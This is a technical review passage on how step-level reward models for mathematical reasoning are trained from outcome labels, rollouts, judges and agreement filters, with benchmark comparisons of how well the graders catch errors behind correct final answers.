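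After filtering, every kept whole-solution verdict equals the outcome, so the assumption that, once the outcome is known, labels are independent of the reasoning holds exactly for these verdicts. It fails for step-level labels because, among solutions with wrong answers, the position of the flagged step still depends on the reasoning.

The assumption about ease is much weaker. Chen and colleagues justify it by arguing that a model can pick up shortcuts from shallow cues, whereas reasoning takes several steps. That argument fits shortcuts such as colours and keywords better than it fits the correctness of a difficult answer. They also define ease by the number of examples a model needs when it starts from random parameters, but developers build graders from language models that have already learned a good deal of mathematics. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the effect may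 weaken if the shortcut is hard to learn or the true mechanism is comparatively simple.

The proof does not close this gap, because it never derives which solution gradient descent will reach. It shows that a representation based only on the shortcut would be enough to predict the reward, then relies on the assumption about ease to conclude that training will favour that representation. The zero then follows because a representation computed from S alone has no information about C beyond what S already contains.

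Chen and colleagues tested models on 472 mathematical problems, both in their normal form and with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. With outcome supervision, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.2% on the normal problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. With step-level supervision, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. This suggests that step-level feedback can keep a solver from falling back on memorised rules. But the experiments did not test graders, so they do not show what happens to a grader when its own step labels have been filtered for agreement with final answers.

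The paper briefly argues that a grader with its own shortcut can still help a solver, provided that the two shortcuts fail in different places. A grader that had learned to predict outcomes would not meet that condition. A solver trained on outcomes can earn its reward with flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and such a grader would pass exactly those solutions.

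## Do step-level graders trained only on outcomes become outcome predictors?

Filtering for agreement with the outcome leaves some information about steps in the data, because solutions with wrong answers keep the labelled position of the error. Some developers train step-level graders using only final answers, which are easy to check, either as direct labels or through rollouts. These graders are the limiting case of the filter, and several groups have measured how well they find errors.

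### Forecasting the answer and checking the step

An outcome label describes a whole solution, so a developer who wants step scores has to decide what it means for each step. The simplest choice is to copy it. In the method of *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), every token of a solution receives the solution's outcome label, and training minimises the squared difference between scores and labels. If many solutions share the same opening steps, some will end in the right answer and others won't. The score with the smallest squared error for that opening is the average of their labels:

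f(opening) = Pr(O = 1 | opening).

A soft rollout label estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer by sampling continuations. The OVM paper classifies scores on partial solutions as values because they estimate this probability, and classifies only scores on complete solutions as rewards.

A grader that forecasts the outcome can still locate errors. If 80% of solutions succeed from one point and 10% succeed after the next step, the drop suggests an error in that step. But an invalid step that leaves the chance of success unchanged causes no drop. If a second mistake cancels the first, as in the solution to 2(x + 3) = 14, the forecast rises at the second mistake. An accurate forecaster should therefore find only the errors that make the final answer wrong. More outcome data would make its forecasts more accurate but wouldn't help it find the other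 errors.

### Rollouts, judges and human annotators

Zhang and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter graders trained on step labels from rollouts, a language-model judge, or humans. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels came from PRM800K. The best-of-8 column below gives the average final-answer accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
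|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three graders rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach right answers through wrong reasoning, since accepting them raises a grader's best-of-8 score. The graders' best-of-8 order was also reversed on ProcessBench's flawed solutions with right answers.

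The best-of-8 half of the reversal is weak evidence, because the three graders' scores span only one point and a simple majority vote among the eight samples scored 66.2, higher than any of them. The ProcessBench differences are much larger. The 6.4-point gap between the grader trained on rollout labels and the one trained on the judge's labels is the cleanest comparison, because only the labels differed. PRM800K contains different solutions, all to MATH problems, so the further ten-point gain from human labels could partly reflect the choice of solutions. The grader trained on human labels also did best on the two Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, although it had seen no Olympiad problems in this training.

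The rollout-trained grader did not simply become a good outcome predictor. A perfect outcome predictor would pass every error-free solution, since all of these have right answers. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained grader passed only 41.3% of them, while the judge-trained grader passed 97.1%. It also located only 12.7% of errors, compared with 24.7% for the judge-trained grader. A likely reason is that even sound steps often fail to lead to the right answer on hard problems, so a grader trained on rollouts can mistake difficulty for error.

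Research on reasoning about images supports this explanation. In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) inspected 57 steps that VisualPRM, a grader trained on rollout-based labels, had misjudged. In 19 cases, the grader gave a low score to the first step, which often only restated the problem. Kuang and colleagues suggest that rollouts from hard problems fail so often that even these harmless steps receive low labels. In another six cases, the grader scored every earlier step highly but marked down a sound final step with the right answer, a mistake that an accurate outcome predictor would also avoid.

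### Where the lowest score falls

If a step-level grader has started judging answers instead of steps, its scores should depend heavily on the final step, where the answer usually appears. Zhang and colleagues tested this in publicly released graders by checking which step received the lowest score. That score largely determines which solution ranks highest, because developers usually combine step scores by multiplying them or taking the minimum. For four graders (EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. If it fell at random in an eight-step solution, it would land on the final step 12.5% of the time. The proportion was much lower for the two graders that Zhang and colleagues released.

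They conclude that tuning graders for best-of-N has shifted them from assessing steps to assessing answers. The measurement is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish the cause. At least three of the four graders were trained partly or wholly on outcomes or rollouts, which could produce the same pattern without any tuning for best-of-N. An accurate forecast of success falls as a solution approaches a wrong answer, and is lowest once the answer is written. The 40% figure also combines solutions with right and wrong answers. A low final score is a sensible forecast if the answer is wrong, but an error if the answer is right and the solution is sound.

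Another test also suggests that the training labels are responsible. Zhang and colleagues found that graders trained on rollouts chose better answers when they scored each solution by its last step alone than when they used the product or minimum of the step scores. For graders trained on judge or human labels, the product and minimum worked better. We would expect this if rollout-trained graders estimate future success, because their final estimate already takes in the whole solution. Multiplying overlapping forecasts counts the same evidence repeatedly.

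### Implicit rewards

Some graders have no separate output for step scores. They use two copies of a language model, one that training changes and one that stays fixed as a reference. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward for a solution y to a problem x as

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to the solution, and β is a scaling constant. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely. Language models write one token at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Training pushes the sum up for right answers and down for wrong ones, and the terms for each step then serve as its score.

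In the paper's experiments on MATH, adding rollout labels from Math-Shepherd, a public set of about 445,000 solutions, brought no further improvement. This may be because rollout labels themselves come from final answers and so had little to add. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other ways to avoid step labels, including FreePRM, which derives pseudo-labels from whether the final answer is right.

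Training constrains only the sum of the step scores. Suppose a three-step solution needs a total reward of 3. Step scores of (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 3) and (5, −4, 2) all fit equally well, although they imply very different judgments of the steps. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call the step scores "weakly identified" for this reason and warn that they may reflect formatting or other features that happen to correlate with success.

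They apply the outcome label at every point in the solution, not just to the total reward. The model's total reward so far, divided by the number of tokens so far, must always predict whether the solution will succeed. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 25.4 to 39.1, while best-of-N accuracy rose only from 26.3 to 28.1. Training the grader to predict outcomes explicitly therefore made it better at locating errors. This makes sense because most flawed solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers, and the predicted chance of success should fall at the step that leads to the wrong answer. The gain may not extend to errors that leave the final answer correct.

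### Adding error locations for wrong answers

The conditional reward model of Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, comes closest to the labels that an agreement filter leaves. It estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first wrong one if all earlier steps were right. The probability that a solution of T steps has no wrong step is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

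For a solution with a right answer, the training loss is −log S(T), which reaches zero only if every h(t) is zero. The model is therefore trained to treat every step in that solution as sound. For a solution with a wrong answer, one loss term pushes S(T) towards zero, and another raises the probability that the first wrong step is the labelled one. Filtered data have the same structure, with no steps flagged in solutions that reach a right answer and one flagged in each solution that doesn't. The difference is that this model's labels come from Math-Shepherd's rollouts, while those in filtered data come from an earlier grader's judgments.

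When the conditional model was trained only on outcomes, without error locations, its best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% with 8 samples to 38.2% with 128. An ordinary outcome grader's accuracy on the same problems fell less, from 51.6% to 49.2%. When the conditional model also had error locations for a tenth of the wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 47.6%. With locations for all of them, it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

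Error locations from wrong answers can thus make a grader much better at predicting outcomes, which is a reason to keep them. It is unknown whether they also helped the grader find errors behind right answers, because the main experiments all measured final-answer accuracy. In those that used reinforcement learning, the conditional model did well even without checks against reference answers. On AIME 2024, for example, a solver trained on its scores reached 43.3%, compared with 30.0% for one trained directly on final-answer correctness. A reward can therefore improve final-answer accuracy even if it treats right answers as proof of sound steps.

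### When only the final step matters

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give the clearest demonstration of a step-level grader becoming an outcome grader. Because a solution is sound only if all its steps are sound, they treat step grading as multiple-instance learning, in which labels exist for groups of items but the model must classify individual items. Here the group is the whole solution, and the items are its prefixes, which consist of the problem with step 1, then with steps 1 and 2, and so on.

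Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. An error stays in every longer prefix, so the labels can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The label of the whole solution is therefore

y = max(y₁, …, y_T) = y_T.

The second equality causes a problem because the last prefix contains the entire solution, so a model can get every group label right by classifying that prefix and ignoring the earlier ones. In most applications of multiple-instance learning, the model has to find which item explains the group's label.

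Jia and colleagues first tried max pooling, which uses the largest error probability predicted for any prefix as the prediction for the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct this way on Math-Shepherd's solutions, using only final-answer correctness as labels. On 1,024 solutions with wrong answers, the average predicted error probability stayed near zero at every early position and rose sharply at the final step. The grader became better at locating errors on the MATH part of ProcessBench at first, but this ability collapsed as training continued.

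To prevent this, they replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

p̂ = Σ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Here pₜ is the predicted error probability for the first t steps. Prefixes with higher predictions get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The temperature α controls how evenly the weight is spread. A very small α brings the sum close to the largest pₜ, and a very large one brings it close to the plain average of all the pₜ.

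Suppose a four-step solution has a wrong answer and its first error is in step 2. The table gives the pooled prediction for three patterns of scores. Training pushes this prediction towards 1.

| Scores for the four prefixes | Maximum | Weighted sum, α = 1 | Weighted sum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (flags only the end) | 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (flags from the error onwards) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
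| 1, 1, 1, 1 (flags everything) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the maximum, all three patterns fit the label perfectly, so the correct one has no advantage. The weighted sum penalises a grader that flags an error only at the end. On this solution alone, it would favour flagging everything, but sound openings also occur in solutions with right answers, where training pushes their scores towards 0. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the correct prefix labels are the unique optimum. Their proof requires a limit on how much more often any sound prefix appears in flawed solutions than in sound ones, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum.

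The weighted sum worked better than the other outcome-based methods tested. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 40.2, compared with 32.5 for an implicit grader and 27.8 for one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The gain was uneven on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the weighted-sum grader passed 84.6% of error-free solutions but located the error in only 11.3% of flawed ones.

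### Random noise and harmless errors

The proof also assumes that each solution's label correctly reflects whether its reasoning is sound. Final-answer labels violate this assumption whenever a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Jia and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tested how harmful such mislabelling is. They took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them sound, and labelled each by whether human annotators had found any error. They then replaced some of the sound solutions with flawed ones labelled as correct.

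| Share of sound solutions replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ProcessBench F1 | 64.31 | 62.43 | 62.42 | 62.81 | 61.95 |

A drop of 2.4 points is small. The 20% figure is close to the rate of right answers reached through flawed steps in ProcessBench's MATH part, but well below the rates in its Olympiad-level parts.

But this noise differs from the noise in real outcome labels, because the inserted solutions only had to contain an error, whether or not it changed the final answer. At the 20% level, the training set had 3,000 flawed solutions labelled as correct and 15,000 labelled as flawed. For most kinds of error, right labels would therefore still have outnumbered wrong ones by about five to one, and a model can learn the correct rule from such a majority.

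Labelling steps by the final answer misses some kinds of error more than others. It labels an invalid step as sound whenever the answer is still correct, which often happens when a solution divides by x without ruling out x = 0. More data labelled this way only reinforces the mistake. The test therefore suggests that occasional mislabelling does little harm, but it doesn't address errors that outcome labels nearly always miss.

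The same paper gives a rough idea of how much a grader gains from better whole-solution labels. With the human-derived labels and Qwen3-4B as the base model, the weighted sum scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, nearly matching a grader trained on the human step labels themselves. With final-answer labels and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it scored 40.2. The solutions, base models and temperatures also differed, so the labels may explain only part of the 24-point gap. Still, a grader evidently can learn to locate errors from one label per solution if that label describes the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues also found that whole-solution verdicts worked better than final-answer checks.

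### Outcome graders that read the steps

A grader trained on outcomes can learn more about steps than the max-pooling result suggests. Zhang and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome grader that normally gives one score to a complete solution, and had it score each solution prefix by prefix. It reached an F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several released step-level graders, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B at 31.5 and both EurusPRM models at about 31. It was roughly ten times their size, so the comparison favors it. The team's own 72B step-level grader scored 78.3.

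Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained outcome and step-level graders in two forms: discriminative graders, which output scores directly, and generative graders, which first write a critique. They tested all four on MMLU-Pro's ten-option multiple-choice questions, which cover 14 subject areas from mathematics to law. The generative outcome grader was the most robust across subjects. The discriminative outcome grader did about as well as its step-level counterpart, and the generative step-level grader did worse than the others.

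The winning grader was trained on critiques written by another model, and the researchers kept a critique only if its verdict on the answer matched the outcome. The grader still performed well after this filtering, but its performance was measured by whether it chose or recognised right answers, which is what the filter selects for.

The choice of measure matters most for the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and at least one wrong step. Lee, Lee and colleagues treat these as cases in which the solver recovered from a mistake, and they report that step-level graders perform particularly poorly on them. Their test counts a grader as correct if it passes the solution, so a step-level grader that finds the wrong step and rejects the solution is marked wrong. With larger base models, outcome graders scored better on these solutions and step-level graders scored worse, which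 could mean that the larger step-level graders caught more errors. The solver may have recovered from a mistake in some of these solutions, but a test that rewards passing all of them doesn't distinguish a grader that recognises recoveries from one that ignores errors.

Lee, Lee and colleagues also checked whether their outcome graders had merely memorised answers. They kept the final step of each of these solutions and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome graders' performance dropped sharply, and more for the 7-billion-parameter models than for the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, so the graders were clearly using the earlier steps. However, steps from another solution may be obviously out of place, which is easier to notice than an invalid inference in an otherwise coherent argument.

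The generative step-level grader may have done poorly for reasons other than step supervision. A language model produced the step labels for MMLU-Pro, so they contained errors. The grader's training data were also filtered more strictly, because every step verdict up to the first error had to match the labels. Long solutions seldom passed this filter, so the grader trained mostly on solutions shorter than those in the test. It did worse in subjects where this length mismatch was larger.

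### Outcome rewards for written reasoning

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training on outcomes need not produce an outcome predictor. The paper's grader reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict on each step and a separate verdict on the outcome. During training, it writes several responses to each solution. A response earns a reward of 1 if its outcome verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of its step verdicts. Training then makes all parts of the better-rewarded responses more likely, including their reasoning and step verdicts.

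This raised the ProcessBench F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 60.3 to 85.2 with only 3,200 labelled solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version that does not produce long reasoning by default, rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Fan and colleagues also trained an implicit grader from the same Instruct model on the same 3,200 outcomes, and it scored 26.7. Even with 197,000 outcomes, it reached only 41.5, well below the 63.8 that the Instruct model scored with a prompt and no training.

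All these runs used the same type of label, so the difference must come from how the grader used it. The written-reasoning grader could already check steps fairly well before training. On a hard problem, checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, so rewarding correct predictions strengthens that skill. An implicit grader has to score each step through small changes in token probabilities, and outcome labels barely constrain how those changes are distributed.

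Fan and colleagues support this explanation with an inequality. Let Z be the grader's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, O the outcome, and R the grader's internal state before it starts to write. If the grader's outcome verdict is wrong with probability e, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(O | R) − H(e) − H(O | Y, R).

The left side is how much information the written reasoning contains about the steps. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before the grader writes anything. The second is the entropy of an event with probability e, which is close to zero for an accurate grader. The third is how uncertain the outcome remains once the step labels are known. If the outcome is hard to guess at first, the grader predicts it well, and the steps largely determine it, the written reasoning must contain information about the steps.

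But the inequality does not guarantee any independent information. If the written reasoning states only the correct outcome, then e is zero and the right side equals the information that the outcome provides about the steps. The inequality holds, but a reader who already knew the outcome would learn nothing from the reasoning. Satisfying the inequality therefore does not show whether a grader checks steps or only predicts answers.

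Outcome training should work less well in tasks where an AI agent uses tools over many turns, because a single bad step is often a poor predictor of whether the task will succeed. On a benchmark of such tasks, outcome training raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. On one part of the benchmark, the largest model got worse.

The ProcessBench scores provide better evidence about errors behind right answers. On the Omni-MATH part, a grader with a catch rate of zero can score at most 79.4, and the trained Thinking model scored 80.0, so it must have caught some of the 259 flawed solutions with right answers. Even if it located the error in 90% of the wrong-answer solutions, which is demanding for Olympiad problems, it must have caught at least 56 of the 259, or 22%. Its scores on the other three parts are below the corresponding limits,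 so they don't show whether it caught any there.

Giving separate verdicts on the steps and the final answer may help explain why the grader still caught such errors after training. A response that flags step 3 and predicts a right answer earns the full reward if the answer is right, but an agreement filter that compares the step verdicts with the outcome would discard that response.

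## What happened when training data were kept only where two signals agreed?

Several groups have trained models on data that passed an agreement filter, but each required different signals to agree. Zhang and colleagues compared rollout labels with a language model's judgments of the steps. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, compared written judgments with human step labels in one run and with the outcome in another. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, compared a verifier's judgments only with one another. *Beyond Correctness* describes a filter that compares a step-level grader's scores with the outcome, but it uses the remaining solutions to train the solver and leaves the grader unchanged.

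| Filter | Signals that must agree | Model trained on the kept data | Fate of a correct flag on a right-answer solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Where a judge and rollouts place the first error | Grader | Usually dropped |
| Khalifa and colleagues, human-label filter | Step verdicts and human step labels | Grader | Kept |
| Khalifa and colleagues, outcome filter | Verdict on the last step and the outcome | Grader | Dropped |
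| Rahman and colleagues | Repeated judgments by one verifier | Grader | Kept if most of the judgments include it |
| *Beyond Correctness* | A frozen grader's scores and the outcome | Solver | Helps to remove the solution |

### Agreement between a judge and rollouts

Zhang and colleagues collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen's mathematical models write six to eight solutions to each. They gave every step a hard rollout label based on eight continuations, then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the same steps. They kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the rollout labels agreed on where the first error was or that there was none. About 40% of 860,000 solutions passed this filter in a first trial, and half of 3 million passed in a larger one.

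The rollout labels depend on the final answer, so the filter treats right-answer solutions much as a filter on the outcome would, even though the final answer is not one of the two signals. When the judge correctly flags a step in a solution with a right answer, the filter keeps the solution only if all eight continuations from that step fail. That is unlikely, because the solution itself reached the right answer from that step, so the filter should remove most of these correct flags. It should keep more of them on very hard problems, where continuations often fail even from sound steps. If the judge misses the error, the filter will usually keep the solution, with every step labelled correct.

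For wrong answers, the filter is stricter than one that checks only the outcome. A flag on step 6 for a mistake in step 2 is consistent with a wrong answer but usually not with the rollouts, which tend to start failing at step 2. The remaining labels should therefore locate errors more accurately.

The filter's effect depends on the labels a developer would otherwise use. The judge's labels on the full dataset would include the errors it correctly flagged in solutions with right final answers, and the filter discards most of these flags. Rollout labels on the full dataset would hardly ever include such flags, so a developer who starts from them benefits from the filter because it removes many of the flawed solutions in which every step is labelled correct.

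### Catch rates after filtering

Zhang and colleagues tested the graders they released, along with several others, on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The table below shows the percentage of these solutions in which each of three graders located the error. All three graders started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The last column is calculated from the others and gives every solution equal weight.

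| Training labels | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Average of the four | All 521 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and rollouts in agreement | 42.9 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 42.9 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Rollout labels (Math-Shepherd) | 0.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The grader trained on filtered data had an average catch rate of 53.9%, compared with 38.2% for the grader trained on human labels and 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, even though the filter should have removed most training examples of the kind of error tested here. The published averages give the seven GSM8K solutions a quarter of the weight, which favors the human-label grader. Weighting all 521 solutions equally widens the gap between the filtered-data and human-label graders from 16 points to 22. The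 best grader from another group averaged 27.8%, and Zhang and colleagues' own 72-billion-parameter grader, trained on data filtered in the same way, averaged 58.1%.

A grader could have a high catch rate simply because it is good at finding errors of every kind. To see how far the skill transfers from wrong-answer solutions to right-answer ones, we need the catch rate for each. The paper also reports ProcessBench results for all flawed solutions, so we can calculate the wrong-answer rates by subtracting the right-answer cases. This assumes that Zhang and colleagues scored the full set and the right-answer cases in the same way.

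| Training labels | MATH: wrong answers | MATH: right answers | OlympiadBench: wrong answers | OlympiadBench: right answers | Omni-MATH: wrong answers | Omni-MATH: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and rollouts in agreement | 68.0 | 68.1 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 47.6 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 31.7 | 30.6 | 28.2 |
| Rollout labels (Math-Shepherd) | 20.6 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

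On MATH and Omni-MATH, the grader trained on filtered data found errors as often in solutions with right final answers as in solutions with wrong ones. It did worse on right-answer solutions only on OlympiadBench, where the grader trained on human labels did too. The human-label grader had also learned mainly from wrong-answer solutions. The grader trained on Math-Shepherd's labels was weak at finding errors overall, and on right-answer solutions it was about half as good as on wrong-answer ones in MATH and OlympiadBench, and less than half as good in Omni-MATH.

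Zhang and colleagues' graders transfer well partly because they cannot use the final answer to decide whether to look for errors in earlier steps. They score each step at its last token, and the underlying Qwen models process text from left to right, so they score those steps before reaching the answer. The grader trained on Math-Shepherd works the same way, so its weaker transfer must have another cause, probably its rollout labels.

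These results show that the filtered grader did not become a pure outcome predictor, which would have caught none of the 521. Its verdicts on right-answer solutions also contain independent information. Of the 500 right-answer solutions in Omni-MATH, 259 are flawed and 241 are sound. The grader located the error in 145 of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 41 of the sound ones. Of these 186 solutions, 78% are flawed, compared with 52% of all 500 and 36% of the remaining 314. A reader who already knows that the answer is right therefore learns at least 0.12 bits, out of a possible 1.00, about whether the reasoning is sound. The true figure is higher if the grader also flagged a wrong location in some of the other 114 flawed solutions.

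### What the Qwen comparison leaves open

The training data for the three 7B graders differed in size and source as well as in labels. Zhang and colleagues' larger filtering run left 1.5 million solutions, several times as many as PRM800K or Math-Shepherd supplied. The solutions also came from different models and problems, so the filtered grader's lead on Omni-MATH could partly reflect more varied training data.

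Another difference is the judge, which has ten times as many parameters as the 7B grader. A small model can improve by learning from a stronger one, regardless of how the training data are filtered. But the grader did more than copy its judge. The released 7B grader reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reached 61.2 when prompted to judge solutions itself.

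A grader trained on unfiltered rollout labels did far worse. Before introducing the judge, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B grader on hard rollout labels from a collection built in the same way, and its average F1 was 40.2. They did not report its catch rate, but its other results put an upper limit on that rate for Omni-MATH. It located the error in 101 of the 759 flawed solutions there (13.3%). Even if all 101 had right answers, its catch rate would be 39%, well below the released grader's 56%. Filtering the rollout labels therefore seems to have raised the catch rate, provided that no other change in training was responsible.

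We can't tell from that comparison how many of the judge's catches the filter lost. To measure that, we would need to compare a grader trained on the judge's labels for a full dataset with one trained only on the part that passed the filter. The trial with 860,000 solutions included both, and their ProcessBench scores were comparable even though the filtered grader had only 40% of the data, but Zhang and colleagues did not publish that grader's catch rate. Comparable scores could hide a loss, because solutions with right answers make up less than a quarter of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench. If a grader's catch rate fell by ten points, the share of all errors it located would fall by little more than two points, and better labels for wrong answers could offset that drop.

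Hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results on the unfiltered 3 million solutions, but hard labels were substantially better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference before filtering. A valid step's soft label stays below 1 if some continuations failed, even after the judge has approved the step.

Other developers have adopted similar filters. *GenPRM* (2025) also combines rollouts with a judge to filter training data for a grader that writes out its reasoning and checks it with code. *Athena* (2025), which covers reasoning about images, instead has a weak model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, each continue from every step eight times, and keeps the labels on which the two agree. This removes labels that depend on the model's strength, such as those for a sound step from which only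 the strong model can reach the right answer. But both signals come from final answers, so the filter still keeps a "correct" label on an invalid step whenever both models can reach the right answer from it.

### Agreement with human labels or with the outcome

Khalifa and colleagues made a more direct comparison by applying two filters to the same kind of data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, judge each step of solutions from PRM800K. The human-label filter kept a judgment only if every verdict matched the human annotation. The outcome filter kept a judgment if its verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the final answer, regardless of its verdicts on earlier steps. About 65,000 judgments passed the human-label filter and 128,000 passed the outcome filter. They then trained the same small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on each set.

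The grader trained on judgments that agreed with the final answer was substantially worse than the one trained on judgments that agreed with step labels, despite having almost twice as much data. This is the clearest evidence that agreement with the outcome is a poor substitute for agreement with good step labels. Khalifa and colleagues did not train a grader on unfiltered judgments, so the result does not show whether the outcome filter did harm.

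The outcome filter removes correct flags on solutions that reach the right answer. QwQ was prompted to stop at the first incorrect step, so a judgment that flags step 3 should end there with the verdict "incorrect". If the final answer is right, the filter discards that judgment. Even if the judge continued past the flagged step, its judgment would often still end in "incorrect" and be discarded, since Khalifa and colleagues noticed that their graders were more likely to mark later steps as incorrect after marking an earlier one.

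However, losing these catches is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because few solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer despite an error. A more plausible cause is that many judgments placed errors at the wrong step. If both filters drew on the same pool of judgments, at least 63,000 of the 128,000 that passed the outcome filter disagreed with the human labels on some step. Zhang and colleagues' filter would have removed many of these, which may be why their grader did well while the one trained on outcome-filtered data did badly.

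The test also provides little evidence about the catch rate. Khalifa and colleagues compared the two graders by beam search, in which the solver (here Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) proposes several next steps, the grader scores them, and only the best partial solutions continue. They measured how often the most common final answer was right on 100 problems from MATH-500.

Beam search can lower a grader's score for correctly rejecting a faulty step. In the solution to 2(x + 3) = 14 where two errors cancel, a grader that rejects the faulty step 2x = 8 removes this path from the search, and its score falls if the remaining paths fail. A grader that accepts the step gets full credit. Graders therefore do well in beam search if they can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, which is what outcome labels should teach. The outcome-filtered grader nevertheless did worse,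 so its training data seem to have been poor even for that purpose. It is unknown whether it also missed more errors in solutions with right answers.

### Agreement among repeated judgments

Rahman and colleagues trained a grader without human labels or known answers. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and had the larger Qwen3-32B judge every solution up to 16 times. They then trained the grader, also based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on one judgment per solution.

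They tried two ways of choosing that judgment. Outcome-level consistency takes a majority vote on the overall verdict and picks a random judgment that gave the winning verdict. Step-level consistency takes a separate vote on each step and picks a judgment that matches the majority on every step. In this paper, "outcome-level" refers to the verifier's own overall verdict, and neither method checks whether the final answer is right. So either method can keep a judgment that catches a faulty step in a solution whose final answer is right.

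The table gives average ProcessBench F1 for graders that output only verdicts and for graders that write a rationale before each verdict.

| How the training judgment was chosen | Verdicts only | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Judgment made with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

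Agreement on every step beat agreement on the overall verdict by 0.9 points without rationales and 0.7 with them. These small differences were not consistent across the four parts of ProcessBench. Without rationales, agreement on the overall verdict was 2 points better on OlympiadBench and 2.4 points worse on Omni-MATH. Repeating the judgment mattered more than the choice of vote, since both kinds of majority beat a single judgment by at least 2.7 points.

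Rahman and colleagues argue that graders trained with the reference answer did worse than those trained on step-level votes because the reference answer anchors the verifier on the outcome, so that it accepts flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the final answer is wrong. This explanation bears directly on outcome filters and is plausible, but their results do not test it, because the two methods also differ in the number of judgments. Step-level consistency uses 16, while the reference-guided method, as described, needs only one. The fairer comparison is with a single judgment made without the reference answer. In that comparison, the reference answer helped by 2.5 points without rationales and 3.4 points with them.

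Rahman and colleagues also labeled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the synthetic labels. Step-level votes matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for single judgments. This is good evidence that voting makes labels more accurate, but they did not report agreement for reference-guided labels or separate the results by whether the final answer was correct. A reference answer could therefore still improve labels for wrong-answer solutions enough to raise overall F1 while making the verifier miss errors in solutions with correct answers.

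Majority voting can also discard correct flags. If a verifier flags a particular error in 60% of its attempts, at least nine of 16 attempts will flag it 72% of the time. If it flags the error in 40% of attempts, a majority will do so only 14% of the time. Voting reinforces judgments that the verifier usually makes and removes those that it makes only occasionally, whether or not they are correct. Flags on subtle errors would therefore tend to vanish from the training data regardless of the final answer, whereas an outcome filter removes flags on even obvious errors if the answer is right.

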